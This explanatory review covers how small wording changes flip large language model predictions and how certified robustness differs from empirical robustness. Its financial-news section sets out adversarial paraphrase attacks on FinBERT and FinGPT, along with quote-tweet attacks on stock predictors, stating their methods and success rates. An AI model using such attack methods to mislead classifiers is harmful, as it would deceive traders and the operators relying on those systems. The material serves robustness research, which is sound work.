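# Prediction instability of large language models under small input changes, and the gap between empirical and certified robustness

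## What does it mean for a model's prediction to be stable?

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. People now also use these models for many other tasks, including classification, which means sorting texts into categories. A model's prediction on a text is stable, or robust, if it stays the same when the wording changes slightly but the meaning does not. Researchers can test stability empirically by altering inputs and counting how often the prediction changes. They can also try to certify it by proving mathematically that no alteration of a specified kind can change the prediction. The two methods often produce very different figures, and interpreting either figure requires knowing which alterations it covers.

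Most of the proofs concern sentiment classification, in which a model labels a tweet or a review as positive, negative or neutral. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on certifying language models, gives an example that could come from a tweet saying an airline's response to delayed flights "was thoughtful". A language model will probably label the sentence positive, but if "polite" replaces "thoughtful", the label may change. The example is an illustration, not a measured result. Wang and colleagues call the two words near-synonyms and the new judgment "potentially incorrect". But "polite" credits the airline with good manners, not with having considered its passengers, and a customer who chooses that word may be holding back praise. If the second sentence is less positive than the first, a model that relabels it has made no mistake. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand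 that the two texts deserve the same label, or write a rule that decides it.

### How a language model assigns a label

Language models produce text, so using one as a classifier takes an extra step. The user writes a prompt, which is the whole input to the model: an instruction to classify the text as positive, negative or neutral, followed by the text. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) works through a complaint about slow restaurant service. The model replies with a full sentence ending in "negative", and a second program then has to pull the label out of the reply. This is usually trivial, but now and then a reply contains none of the label words. The alternative is to skip the free text, compute the probability that the model gives to each label word as the next word, and take the largest:

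label(x) = the y in Y with the highest Pr(y | x)

Here x is the prompt and Y is the set of label words. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method with three openly downloadable models, reading the label from the first token, or unit of text, the model generates.

Suppose a model gives a tweet probabilities of 0.48 for positive, 0.42 for neutral and 0.10 for negative. If replacing a word with a synonym moves 0.04 from positive to neutral, the label becomes neutral, although the probabilities have barely changed. The same shift would not change the label of a tweet that started at 0.95 for positive.

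A perturbation is a small change to the input text. A flip occurs when the model predicts a different label for the perturbed text x̃ than for the original text x, written f(x̃) ≠ f(x), where f gives the predicted label. A reply that changes its phrasing but keeps its label does not count as a flip. Labels can also differ for reasons other than the perturbation. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* that these models can give different outputs on two runs with identical input. Testers must remove or measure that variation before they attribute a flip to the perturbation.

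Stability also differs from accuracy. A classifier that answers "positive" to every tweet never flips, and a flip can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Most measures of robustness therefore compare f(x̃) with the correct label y.

### Which changes count

Any claim about stability refers to a perturbation set, the collection of changed versions of one input that a test or a proof takes into account. The usual notation is B(x). Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give a definition for synonyms on which much later work builds. For the word at each position i they fix a list S(x, i) of permitted substitutes, which includes the original word, and then let every position vary independently:

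B(x) = { x̃ : x̃ᵢ is in S(x, i) for every position i }

If the lists allow three choices for "great", two for "crew", two for "awful" and only the original for "food", then B(x) for the tweet "great crew, awful food" has 3 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 12 members. Because the choices multiply, long texts have enormous sets. Among the film reviews that Jia and colleagues used, the median review had 10³¹ versions and the largest had 10²⁷¹.

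The lists approximate human judgments of meaning. Jia and colleagues build theirs from the eight nearest neighbours of each word in a space of word vectors (lists of numbers that place similar words close together), adjusted so that antonyms lie far apart. A language model then removes substitutes that make the text implausible. A perturbation is meaning-preserving if it leaves the correct answer unchanged for a human reader. A procedure like this one often judges that correctly but not always, and might well accept "polite" as a substitute for "thoughtful".

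For typos, stability has to be defined over a different set of texts. The standard measure is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Dropping a letter from "thoughtful" takes one edit, and swapping its last two letters takes two. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) defines a prediction as robust at distance k if the correct label scores higher than every other label on all texts within k edits. This set is easy to define exactly, but it contains more than typos. For example, "The flight is now on time" and "The flight is not on time" are one edit apart but have opposite meanings.

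The same thing happens, more severely, when the set allows any k words to be replaced by any other words. Distance here is Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. "Thoughtful" is as close to "rude" as it is to "polite", so full robustness at distance one would require a model to give all three versions of the airline sentence the same label. Researchers accept this because the set needs no synonym list, so a proof over it covers any synonym list an attacker might use, provided the attacker changes at most k words.

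Free paraphrase has no such simple rule. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) introduces a benchmark of queries that ask for the same thing in different words. This is closer to how users' wording varies than one-word substitution is. Nobody can list every paraphrase of a sentence, so a test covers only the ones that somebody wrote down.

Finally, the text around the tweet can change while the tweet stays the same. Zhou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of prompt change, both trivial to a human reader. Format perturbations alter the structure of the prompt template but not its core, and text perturbations add keyboard typos, invisible characters, look-alike letters or markup.

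A proof over one of these sets does not apply to another. *Text-CRS* (2023), which treats synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion as separate operations, reports a certified accuracy of 0% for two earlier methods on the last three, because those methods can prove things only about substitution. The size of the set also matters, since an impressive figure may simply reflect a small set. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) states that, for the vectors a model uses to represent texts, adding members to the declared family of meaning-preserving edits can weaken a guarantee but never strengthen it.

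The same work also defines a second family of edits that change the meaning, such as adding a negation or changing a quantity. It compares the largest movement of the vector under harmless edits with the smallest movement under significant ones, and looks for a gap between them. This comparison exposes a classifier that always outputs "positive", which would pass any test made only of harmless edits. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, considers choosing the right property to prove one of the hardest and least discussed problems in the field.

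### Average, worst case and proof

Once the set of allowed perturbations is fixed, one can measure the model's average performance over random members of it. Zhou and colleagues do this by drawing 200 perturbations for each of 200 examples in a task and measuring accuracy on the results. This average is the natural measure for an operator whose users make ordinary, undirected mistakes.

A model can have high average accuracy over perturbed inputs and still fail on some version of every input. If every tweet in a collection has 1,000 permitted versions and the model misclassifies exactly three of each tweet's versions, its average accuracy over random versions is 99.7%. Its true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly on every member of the perturbation set, is zero. A tester who draws 200 of a tweet's 1,000 versions at random will miss all three errors about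 half the time.

Worst-case performance matters when someone may deliberately attack the model or when even rare failures are unacceptable. An attack searches the perturbation set for a version of the input that the model gets wrong. Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a given attack, and papers usually report it as empirical robustness. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that the attack turns wrong. Both depend on how thoroughly the attack searches. *CERT-ED* (2024), which concerns edit distance, stops each attack after ten minutes and counts a timeout as a failed attack, so some inputs may count as robust only because the attack ran out of time. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* recommends reporting performance on the worst prompt wording as a lower bound, but this bound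 covers only the wordings in the benchmark, and the model could do worse on others.

Certified robustness is stricter than empirical robustness because it requires a proof that no member of the perturbation set changes the prediction. With some methods, the proof holds with a stated confidence, such as 95%. Albarghouthi writes the property for synonyms in the form computer scientists use for ordinary programs: if every word of the input comes from the synonym set of the original word, then the output label is y. For example, replacing "amazing" with "outstanding" in a positive film review must not change the predicted label to negative. The proof has to establish this without running the model on each version. Jia and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, a range containing every value the network can take over the set.

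Such a check can prove that a prediction is stable, but failing it doesn't prove that the prediction is unstable. The ranges also contain values that no permitted text produces, so a proof can fail even when the model is right on every permitted version of the input.

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) defines certified accuracy as the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a certificate exists. The formula in *CluCERT* counts the inputs whose certified radius, the largest number of changed words or characters for which the certificate holds, is at least a chosen size. The two definitions agree only if a wrongly classified input receives no radius. For a single tweet, the radius is a lower limit on the number of changes the model can withstand. If a proof covers one changed word and an attack changes the prediction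 with four, the largest number the model can withstand is one, two or three.

### How the accuracies are ordered

The measures stand in a fixed order, where clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that the model classifies correctly:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy

This ordering can be checked one input at a time. If the model is right on an input and a certificate exists, the model is right on every member of B(x), so the input counts toward true robust accuracy. If the model is right on every member, no attack confined to B(x) can succeed. Since B(x) contains the original text, an input that the model already gets wrong also counts as an error under attack. Accuracy averaged over random changes is at least as high as true robust accuracy, but its place in the ordering is not otherwise fixed. It can even exceed clean accuracy,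 and Zhou and colleagues found tasks on which perturbations helped.

In a hypothetical test, a model labels 90 of 100 tweets correctly. An attack that swaps synonyms makes 30 of those labels wrong and leaves 60 right, so its success rate is 30 out of 90, or 33%. A proof method using the same synonym lists proves that 20 of the correct labels are stable. True robust accuracy is therefore between 20% and 60%. The range is this wide because, for 40 tweets, the attack found no flip and the proof method found no proof. A better attack might break 15 of them and a tighter proof might cover 10 others, which would narrow the range to between 30% and 45% without any change to the model.

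On small problems, researchers can compute true robust accuracy by running a network on every allowed version of every test sentence. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) did this for up to three typos per sentence, each replacing a letter with one fixed neighbour on the keyboard. The review "you've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, which gives 26 versions with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, or 2,951 in all. One network, trained on the output of an attack, had a clean accuracy of 79.0% and an accuracy under that attack of 74.9%, but its true robust accuracy was only 25.8%. Another, trained to make its robustness easier to prove, had a clean accuracy of 74.2%, and its accuracy under attack and true robust accuracy were both 73.1%. These networks were shallow and far smaller than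 any current language model, but they show that accuracy under attack can match true robust accuracy or greatly overstate it.

The ordering holds only if all the figures concern the same model, inputs and perturbation set. An attack that uses typos can push accuracy below the certified accuracy for synonyms without contradicting the certificate. The condition about the model is easier to overlook. Many certificates for language models apply to a smoothed classifier, which returns the majority vote of the original model (the base classifier) over many randomly altered copies of the input. Such a certificate does not cover the base classifier used alone. Wang and colleagues certify a smoothed version of ChatGPT-3.5 but run their attacks with Vicuna, a different model, so their certified accuracy and attack results do not give lower and upper bounds on the robustness of the same system.

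## How often do language models change their answers when only the wording changes?

Published estimates range from about 1% of answers to more than half. The rate depends on the task, the model, and whether testers alter texts at random or search for a version that makes the model fail. Estimates for sentiment classification alone cover most of this range.

### Reviews and comments

In *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance*, Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues (2024) asked the ChatGPT of 2023 to label each review as positive, negative or neutral, then asked again after changing one word. The texts were Amazon product reviews and shorter sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) dataset. The table gives ChatGPT's accuracy before and after each kind of change.

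| Perturbation | Amazon reviews | SST film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 80.7% |
| Typo | 76.4% | 61.3% |
| Synonym | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| Look-alike characters | 65.4% | 74.2% |
| Sound-alike word | 84.5% | 74.2% |

Synonyms were the most successful attack on both datasets, with reported success rates of 36% on Amazon reviews and 52% on SST. These rates are less comparable than they look. The paper's formula divides successful attacks by all test samples, while the usual method divides by the initially correct predictions. If the Amazon figure follows the paper's formula, the usual method would raise it to about 41%.

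The SST figure has a bigger problem, since it appears to come from only 31 sentences. Ouyang and colleagues list 1,101, but no whole number of correct answers out of 1,101 gives 61.29%, 38.71% or 74.19%. Those accuracies equal 19, 12 and 23 out of 31, and the clean accuracy equals 25 out of 31. If so, the success rate would be 13 out of 25, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about a third and 70%.

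One successful attack replaced "fabric" with "cloth" in a description of a film's "fabric" of complex ideas, and the label changed from positive to neutral. The new phrase is clumsy but no less favourable, so the change of label is a real error, though few human writers would provoke it. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the system is robust and only somewhat weaker against synonyms, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 89% to 58%.

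Some flips would have happened even if the text had stayed the same. In *An Overview of Model Uncertainty and Variability in LLM-based Sentiment Analysis*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same restaurant review 100 times and asked for a score from 0 (entirely negative) to 1 (entirely positive). The scores ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have labeled the review positive in some runs and negative in others.

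Updating a model can also change its answers. Ouyang and colleagues compared the June and December 2023 versions of ChatGPT on the same Amazon reviews with the same settings, and found that the later version was worse at recognising neutral reviews. A stability figure therefore applies to the particular model version tested.

Rewording the instruction while leaving the text unchanged can also change the answers. In a study published in February 2026, GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, classified 100,000 Spanish comments about four Latin American presidents under each of ten differently worded prompts. Most pairs of prompts gave significantly different results, except for one pair with similar grammar. Some replies mixed the categories, added explanations or switched to another language. With 100,000 comments, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, so significance is a weak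 guide to the size of the effect. Conversely, two prompts can produce identical totals while classifying many individual comments differently, because the changes cancel out.

Changing the form of the requested answer has a similar effect. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues asked Mixtral 8x22B, an openly downloadable model, for a label in one prompt and a numerical score in another. It labelled some restaurant reviews negative but gave them fairly high scores.

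### Financial news and tweets

Traders feed news and tweets into sentiment classifiers, so some people have a reason to look for wordings that fool the classifiers. Leippold and Turetken (*Battle of Transformers*, 2024) designed such an attack on two models adapted to finance: FinBERT, a comparatively small classifier, and FinGPT, which has broader training. They tested it on three public datasets, including one of tweets about financial news.

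The attack uses GPT-4o as a writer. According to tommijohnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, a review of the version that appeared in the *Journal of Banking and Finance* in 2026, GPT-4o produces 25 paraphrases of each sentence. The attacker then ranks them by a ratio:

score(x̃) = similarity of x and x̃ according to GPT-4o / similarity of x and x̃ according to the target model

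A high score means that GPT-4o represents the two sentences as nearly identical while the target represents them as quite different. GPT-4o checks that the sentiment is unchanged, and the attacker tries the best three candidates. Leippold and Turetken call the method white-box, meaning that it uses the target's internals. The review calls it black-box because it needs no gradients, but computing the ratio still requires the target's internal representation of each sentence.

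The review reports these results:

- On the Financial PhraseBank, a set of sentences about companies and the economy, FinBERT's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0% and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%.
- FinBERT changed its prediction on 30% of the attacked PhraseBank sentences and FinGPT on 22%.
- On the tweets, FinBERT's flip rate was 54%. On a third set, of financial news, it was 50%. FinGPT's rates on these two sets were in the low forties.

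The PhraseBank figures are lower partly because the models had trained on those sentences, so the tweets are a better guide to how the classifiers would behave on new text. All the rates include any paraphrases that GPT-4o wrongly judged to have the same meaning as the original.

Many of the errors involved single words that usually signal good or bad news. FinBERT labelled a company's loss positive when the loss "narrowed" and negative when it "fell". It also labelled a neutral sales forecast negative when the forecast said sales would "fall between" two amounts. FinGPT's answers mostly changed from positive to neutral, as happened with 35% of its positive predictions on the tweets, while FinBERT's more often changed from positive to negative. For a trader who buys on good news and sells short on bad, a change from positive to neutral cancels a trade, while a change from positive to negative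 reverses it. Two models that change their answers equally often can therefore cost the trader very different amounts.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, put this kind of attack into mathematical form. Let e_P(x) be the vector that a reference model assigns to text x, and e_M(x) the vector that the target assigns to it. The attacker looks for the text x̃ that solves

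maximise ‖e_M(x̃) − e_M(x)‖ subject to ‖e_P(x̃) − e_P(x)‖ ≤ η

where η is the largest change in meaning that the reference model is allowed to register. For small η, the maximum is approximately η√λ\*. Here λ\* is the largest ratio, over all directions of rewording, between the squared movement in the target and the squared movement in the reference model. A sentence with a large λ\* is easy to attack because some rewording that looks negligible to the reference model moves the target a long way. Whether the label flips also depends on how close the sentence was to the boundary between two labels.

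Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, report a success rate of 93.4% for a different attack, in tests whose models include FinBERT and whose datasets include the Financial PhraseBank. The two attacks search differently and accept different rewordings, so the 30% and 93.4% figures depend on the attack as well as the model.

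In an older study, *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) estimated what such errors might cost. They attacked three models that use tweets and price data to predict whether a share will rise or fall. These were small neural networks of earlier designs, not large language models. Since an attacker can't edit other people's tweets, they added a quote tweet that repeated a genuine tweet with one word replaced. This changed 12% to 20% of correct predictions, depending on the model and search method, compared with 5% to 12% for random replacements.

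In a simulation of about two years of trading on one model's predictions, an investor who started with $10,000 finished with about $7,500 without the attack and $4,300 with it. The added tweets did not always make sense. One said that details of a company's plans would be "exercised in" on Tuesday, where the original said "filled in". The models were reacting to the presence of an extra message as well as its wording, so the result is only loosely comparable with a flip caused by paraphrase.

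### Accuracy under everyday noise

Attack results give little idea of how often ordinary users will see unstable answers. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this more directly by applying fixed kinds of perturbation to well-known benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Its October 2026 version covers two commercial models from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Llama and Qwen families. The main tests use six multiple-choice benchmarks on subjects including general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic.

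The perturbations fall into four groups. Word-level changes include adding typos or extra spaces, splitting or merging words, and removing very common words such as "of". Padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks to each end of the prompt. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory rewording. Paraphrasing, which Romanou and colleagues did with GPT-4o, changes the vocabulary, sentence structure or both.

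Not all of these changes are small. By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, so a question can easily have errors in half its words, far more than the single typo Ouyang and colleagues put into a review.

Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check whether the altered questions kept the information needed to reach the original answer. They checked 100 examples per benchmark for each of the four riskiest kinds of change (typos, dropped words, merged words and split words). GPT-5 found five failures in 2,400 examples, which gives the reported preservation rate of 99.8%. The failures involved critical wording, such as a split in the phrase "greater than". Three human experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time. For the paraphrases, about 98% of human quality ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. These checks show that a careful reader could still find the answer,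 but not that a person would find a question full of typos as easy as the original.

The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost. Each entry gives the loss for the most damaging perturbation in its group, averaged over the six benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
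| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The table shows the worst case in each group, so it overstates the effect of a typical perturbation. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points when runs of extra spaces interrupted the text, 4.3 with typos, 1.9 with split words and 0.2 with spaces around punctuation. The estimates also vary considerably between benchmarks. The 95% interval for word-level changes is 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5, so the two models can't be ranked firmly from the table. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and Romanou and colleagues regard its results as a lower limit on what it can do.

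Paraphrases did little harm to most models. All three kinds of paraphrase raised Llama 3.1-70B's accuracy by about two points, and GPT-5 was the only model to lose more than 1.2 points. Models may handle natural rewording well, but Romanou and colleagues point out that a paraphrase from GPT-4o may also make a question easier by replacing unusual wording with standard wording. A paraphrase by a hurried user might not have that effect.

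Padding hurt the open-weight models most, although it leaves every word of the question intact. Llama 3.1-8B had the largest loss in the table, falling from 43.5% to 21.9% when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. This drop is the source of the paper's headline figure of about 21%, and it left the model scoring roughly what guessing among four or five options would achieve. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the same padding left the model at 10.7%, well below guessing. A score that low suggests that many replies did not contain an answer the scoring program could read. Some critics argue that scoring accounts for much of the measured sensitivity in general.

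According to Romanou and colleagues, Sclar and colleagues found in 2024, when they introduced the FormatSpread method, that changes to capital letters, spaces and separators could significantly affect performance. *Brittlebench* extends such tests to commercial models, where padding lowered performance by less than two points.

Perturbations can also compound. When Romanou and colleagues applied two in succession to questions from the knowledge benchmark MMLU, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by up to about 45%, and the result depended on their order. Adding more typos steadily lowered the accuracy of the two larger models they tested, Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, but extra spaces and line breaks had little consistent effect.

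Letting a model reason step by step before answering helped only slightly. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, typos, dropped words and extra spaces lowered accuracy by 2.8 points without such reasoning and by 2.4 points with it. Both losses were smaller than the 5.1-point average for the same three perturbations in the main results. This analysis excluded questions where the program could not extract an answer, and clean accuracy without step-by-step reasoning was 92.0%, compared with 78.6% in the main results. The two analyses may differ in other ways, but these differences are another reason to ask how much of the main effect comes from replies the program could not read.

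Wording changes did more harm when the model's output had to be exactly right, as in code. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the altered words into their programs. If the prompt had split the word "number" in two, the program might contain a variable name with a space in it, which prevents the code from running even though its logic is sound. Results on arithmetic word problems varied more. Padding cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.1% to 20.5% but lowered Llama 3.3-70B's by only 4.5 points, and added context raised the Llama model's score by nearly 12 points.

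### Rankings and variance

Perturbations affect some models' scores more than others, so they can change how models rank. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each task before and after each perturbation and found that a single perturbation changed the order in 63% of cases. A perturbation that lowered all scores equally would do limited harm, because people often use benchmark scores to choose between models.

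A changed ranking can still be close to the original. With six models, Spearman's correlation, the usual measure of agreement between rankings, falls from 1 to 0.94 when two neighbours swap places. It averaged 0.82 for typos, roughly equivalent to three such swaps, and 0.63 for padding with line breaks. Models with nearly equal scores can trade places after very small changes, and Llama 3.3-70B and Llama 3.1-70B started less than two points apart. The 63% is therefore a good reason to distrust narrow leads on a leaderboard, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a model with a 20-point lead is better.

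*Brittlebench* also estimates how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording and how much comes from some questions being harder than others. Let Y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, D the question and P the perturbation. The total variance then splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

E_P[Y | D] is the share of a question's versions that the model answers correctly. The first term measures how much this share differs between questions, which reflects their difficulty for that model. The second term measures how much correctness changes between versions of the same question, averaged over questions. Romanou and colleagues sum each term across benchmarks, then define a model's brittleness as the second term's share of the total.

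Suppose a test has four questions, each in many versions. The model correctly answers every version of two questions, half the versions of the third and no version of the fourth. Its overall accuracy is 62.5%, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. Only the third question contributes to the wording term. Its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and averaging over the four questions gives a wording term of 0.0625. Brittleness is therefore 0.0625 / 0.234, or about 27%. Twice the wording term is the probability that two randomly drawn versions of the same question get different marks, which here is 12.5%.

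By this measure, wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than 25% in the commercial ones. These figures are shares of the variance, not of the answers. A model that gets nearly everything right has little variance, so a few changed answers can account for a large share of it. Wording also accounted for more than half the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science. Romanou and colleagues offer a similar explanation for these results, which is that many models have now learned most of the material, so the remaining variance comes largely from how it is presented.

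The wording share is an upper bound on the effect of wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each question only once, so the second term also includes any random variation between runs, like that in GPT-4o's restaurant scores. They set Claude Opus 4.5 to minimise random choice, but that setting may still leave some variation in models that companies run on their own servers. The share also depends on the chosen perturbations, since a harsher set would increase it. However, the measure misses some changes in answers, because Y stays at 0 when a new wording moves a model from one wrong answer to another.

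### Smaller and more natural changes

A fall in accuracy can hide flips as well, because gains cancel losses. If a perturbation makes ten answers wrong and corrects eight others out of 100, accuracy drops by only two points although 18 results have changed. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, count changes in both directions:

U = (100 / N) × Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|

Here oᵢ is 1 if the model is right on the original version of example i and 0 if it is wrong, mᵢ is defined the same way for the modified version, and N is the number of examples. GPT-4o generated the modifications, which were much lighter than those in *Brittlebench*: one misspelled word, a synonym, or a sentence turned from active to passive. For the classification tasks, four human annotators checked each example and chose the correct label for the modified text without seeing the original label. Some modifications, such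 as adding "not", can change the correct answer, and the model then has to change its answer too.

The effect depended heavily on the task. In one task, models had to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to. Switching between active and passive voice changed correctness on 9.5% of examples for GPT-5, 15.8% for both Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek R1, 26.3% for GPT-4o and 30.5% for Llama 3.1. Misspellings changed it on 2% to 7%. In grade-school mathematics, misspellings changed correctness on at most 2% of examples for every model, and switching voice changed it on 1% to 6%. Each test had only about 100 examples, so differences of a few points may be chance, but the large gap between voice and spelling in the pronoun task is less likely to be chance.

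In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova and colleagues found that fluent changes to grammar or style did more damage than misspellings across most tasks. *Brittlebench* found almost the reverse, with typos lowering scores by several points and paraphrases usually by less than one. Differences in design explain much of the disagreement. *Brittlebench* may put typos into half the words of a question, while *FLUKE* alters very little. The tasks also differ in how much they depend on wording. A question about a scientific fact keeps its content when rephrased, but the position of names in a sentence is one of the main clues to what a pronoun refers to. Neither result supports a general rule about whether models are more sensitive to typos or to paraphrase.

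Larger and newer models did better on some tests, though not consistently. Among three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the mathematics problems, the average value of U fell from 10.8% at 8 billion parameters to 4.2% at 70 billion, but was 5.5% at 405 billion. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which are trained to reason at length, were more stable than the other large models in mathematics, pronoun resolution and sentiment analysis. They were less stable at finding names of people, places and organisations in a text, where DeepSeek R1's average was 13.0%, compared with 6.4% for Llama 3.1. Telling GPT-5 exactly what kind of change had been made to the text brought no consistent improvement.

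Opinion questions have no correct answers, so testers have to compare the answers with one another. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) gave five models 200 such questions, each with five human-checked paraphrases, and allowed only the answers yes, no and neither. They used settings meant to remove random variation. DeepSeek Reasoner and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to phrasing. In automated surveys and policy screening, rewording a question could therefore change the recorded result without anyone noticing an error.

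Alhetelah and Ahmad attribute the differences more to reasoning design and to alignment, the training that shapes how a model responds to people, than to size. But five models that differ in age, developer, size and training at once are too few to separate those causes. Their explanation fits the results for the three sizes of Llama, where the largest model was no more stable than the middle one.

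## How much of the measured instability comes from the model, and how much from the test?

A recorded flip can have causes other than a model's sensitivity to wording. The scoring program may have parsed a reply incorrectly, the model may vary between runs on identical input, or the perturbation may have changed the meaning of the text. These problems inflate estimates of instability. Average accuracy can hide instability, because gains on some inputs cancel losses on others. Scoring errors explain some of the largest reported swings in accuracy, but many flips remain after testers correct for them.

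### Scoring errors

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the templates differed in their instructions, the labels on the answer options (letters or numbers) and the reply format they requested.

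Hua and colleagues scored the models in two ways. Conventional scoring took the most probable option as the model's answer on multiple-choice questions and, for most open questions, used fixed rules to compare the reply with a reference answer. For the second method, they used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether the full reply matched the correct answer.

The scoring method strongly affected the measured instability of Gemma-2, a small open-weight model from Google, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. With conventional scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a model judged the answers instead, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Guessing among four options would also score 25%, so the option probabilities under the worst template probably had little to do with the answer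 Gemma-2 would have written.

The judge also made rankings more stable. On ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings of the four open-weight models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the conventional program could already recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods gave almost the same ranking stability. The judge also cut the standard deviation for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.14 to 0.02, so the use of newer models does not explain the improvement.

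These results weaken any estimate of instability that depends on rigid scoring, including some of the padding results in *Brittlebench*. They are less reassuring for an operator whose own software reads labels just as rigidly. If a new prompt format makes that software record a positive tweet as neutral, the system is unstable in use, although the remedy is to fix the software rather than the model.

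Hua and colleagues also had three students mark by hand one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. All 12 answers received the same mark on 73% of the questions, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But the mark changed at least once on the other 27%. It changed on 12% of the factual questions in SimpleQA and 48% of the questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, it changed on 14% of the questions, even though Gemma-2's overall accuracy was almost constant.

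A change somewhere among 12 templates is much more likely than a change between any two of them. The study's agreement statistic, Fleiss' κ, gives a limit on the second figure:

share of template pairs with different marks = (1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of all answers that are correct. For the combined benchmarks κ is 0.81, and 2p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.5, so two randomly chosen templates gave different marks on at most about 9% of questions. Some of these differences have other causes. The MATH templates, for instance, also changed the worked examples in the prompt.

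### Variation between runs

Hua and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token. Many applications instead choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how often less probable tokens appear. If a model labels a tweet positive with probability p and neutral otherwise, two runs on the same tweet disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 32% when p is 0.8. A tester who compares one answer before a perturbation with one answer after it would then record a flip 32% of the time even if the perturbation had no effect.

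Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, treat the problem as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the original and perturbed inputs produce the same distribution of answers. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model k times on the original input and k times on the perturbed input.
2. Compute the similarity between pairs of answers to the original input, and between answers to the original and answers to the perturbed input.
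3. Measure how far apart these two collections of similarities are.
4. Pool all 2k answers, split them at random into two groups of k, and measure the distance again. Repeat this B times.

If c of the B random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + c) / (1 + B). A small p-value means that variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference.

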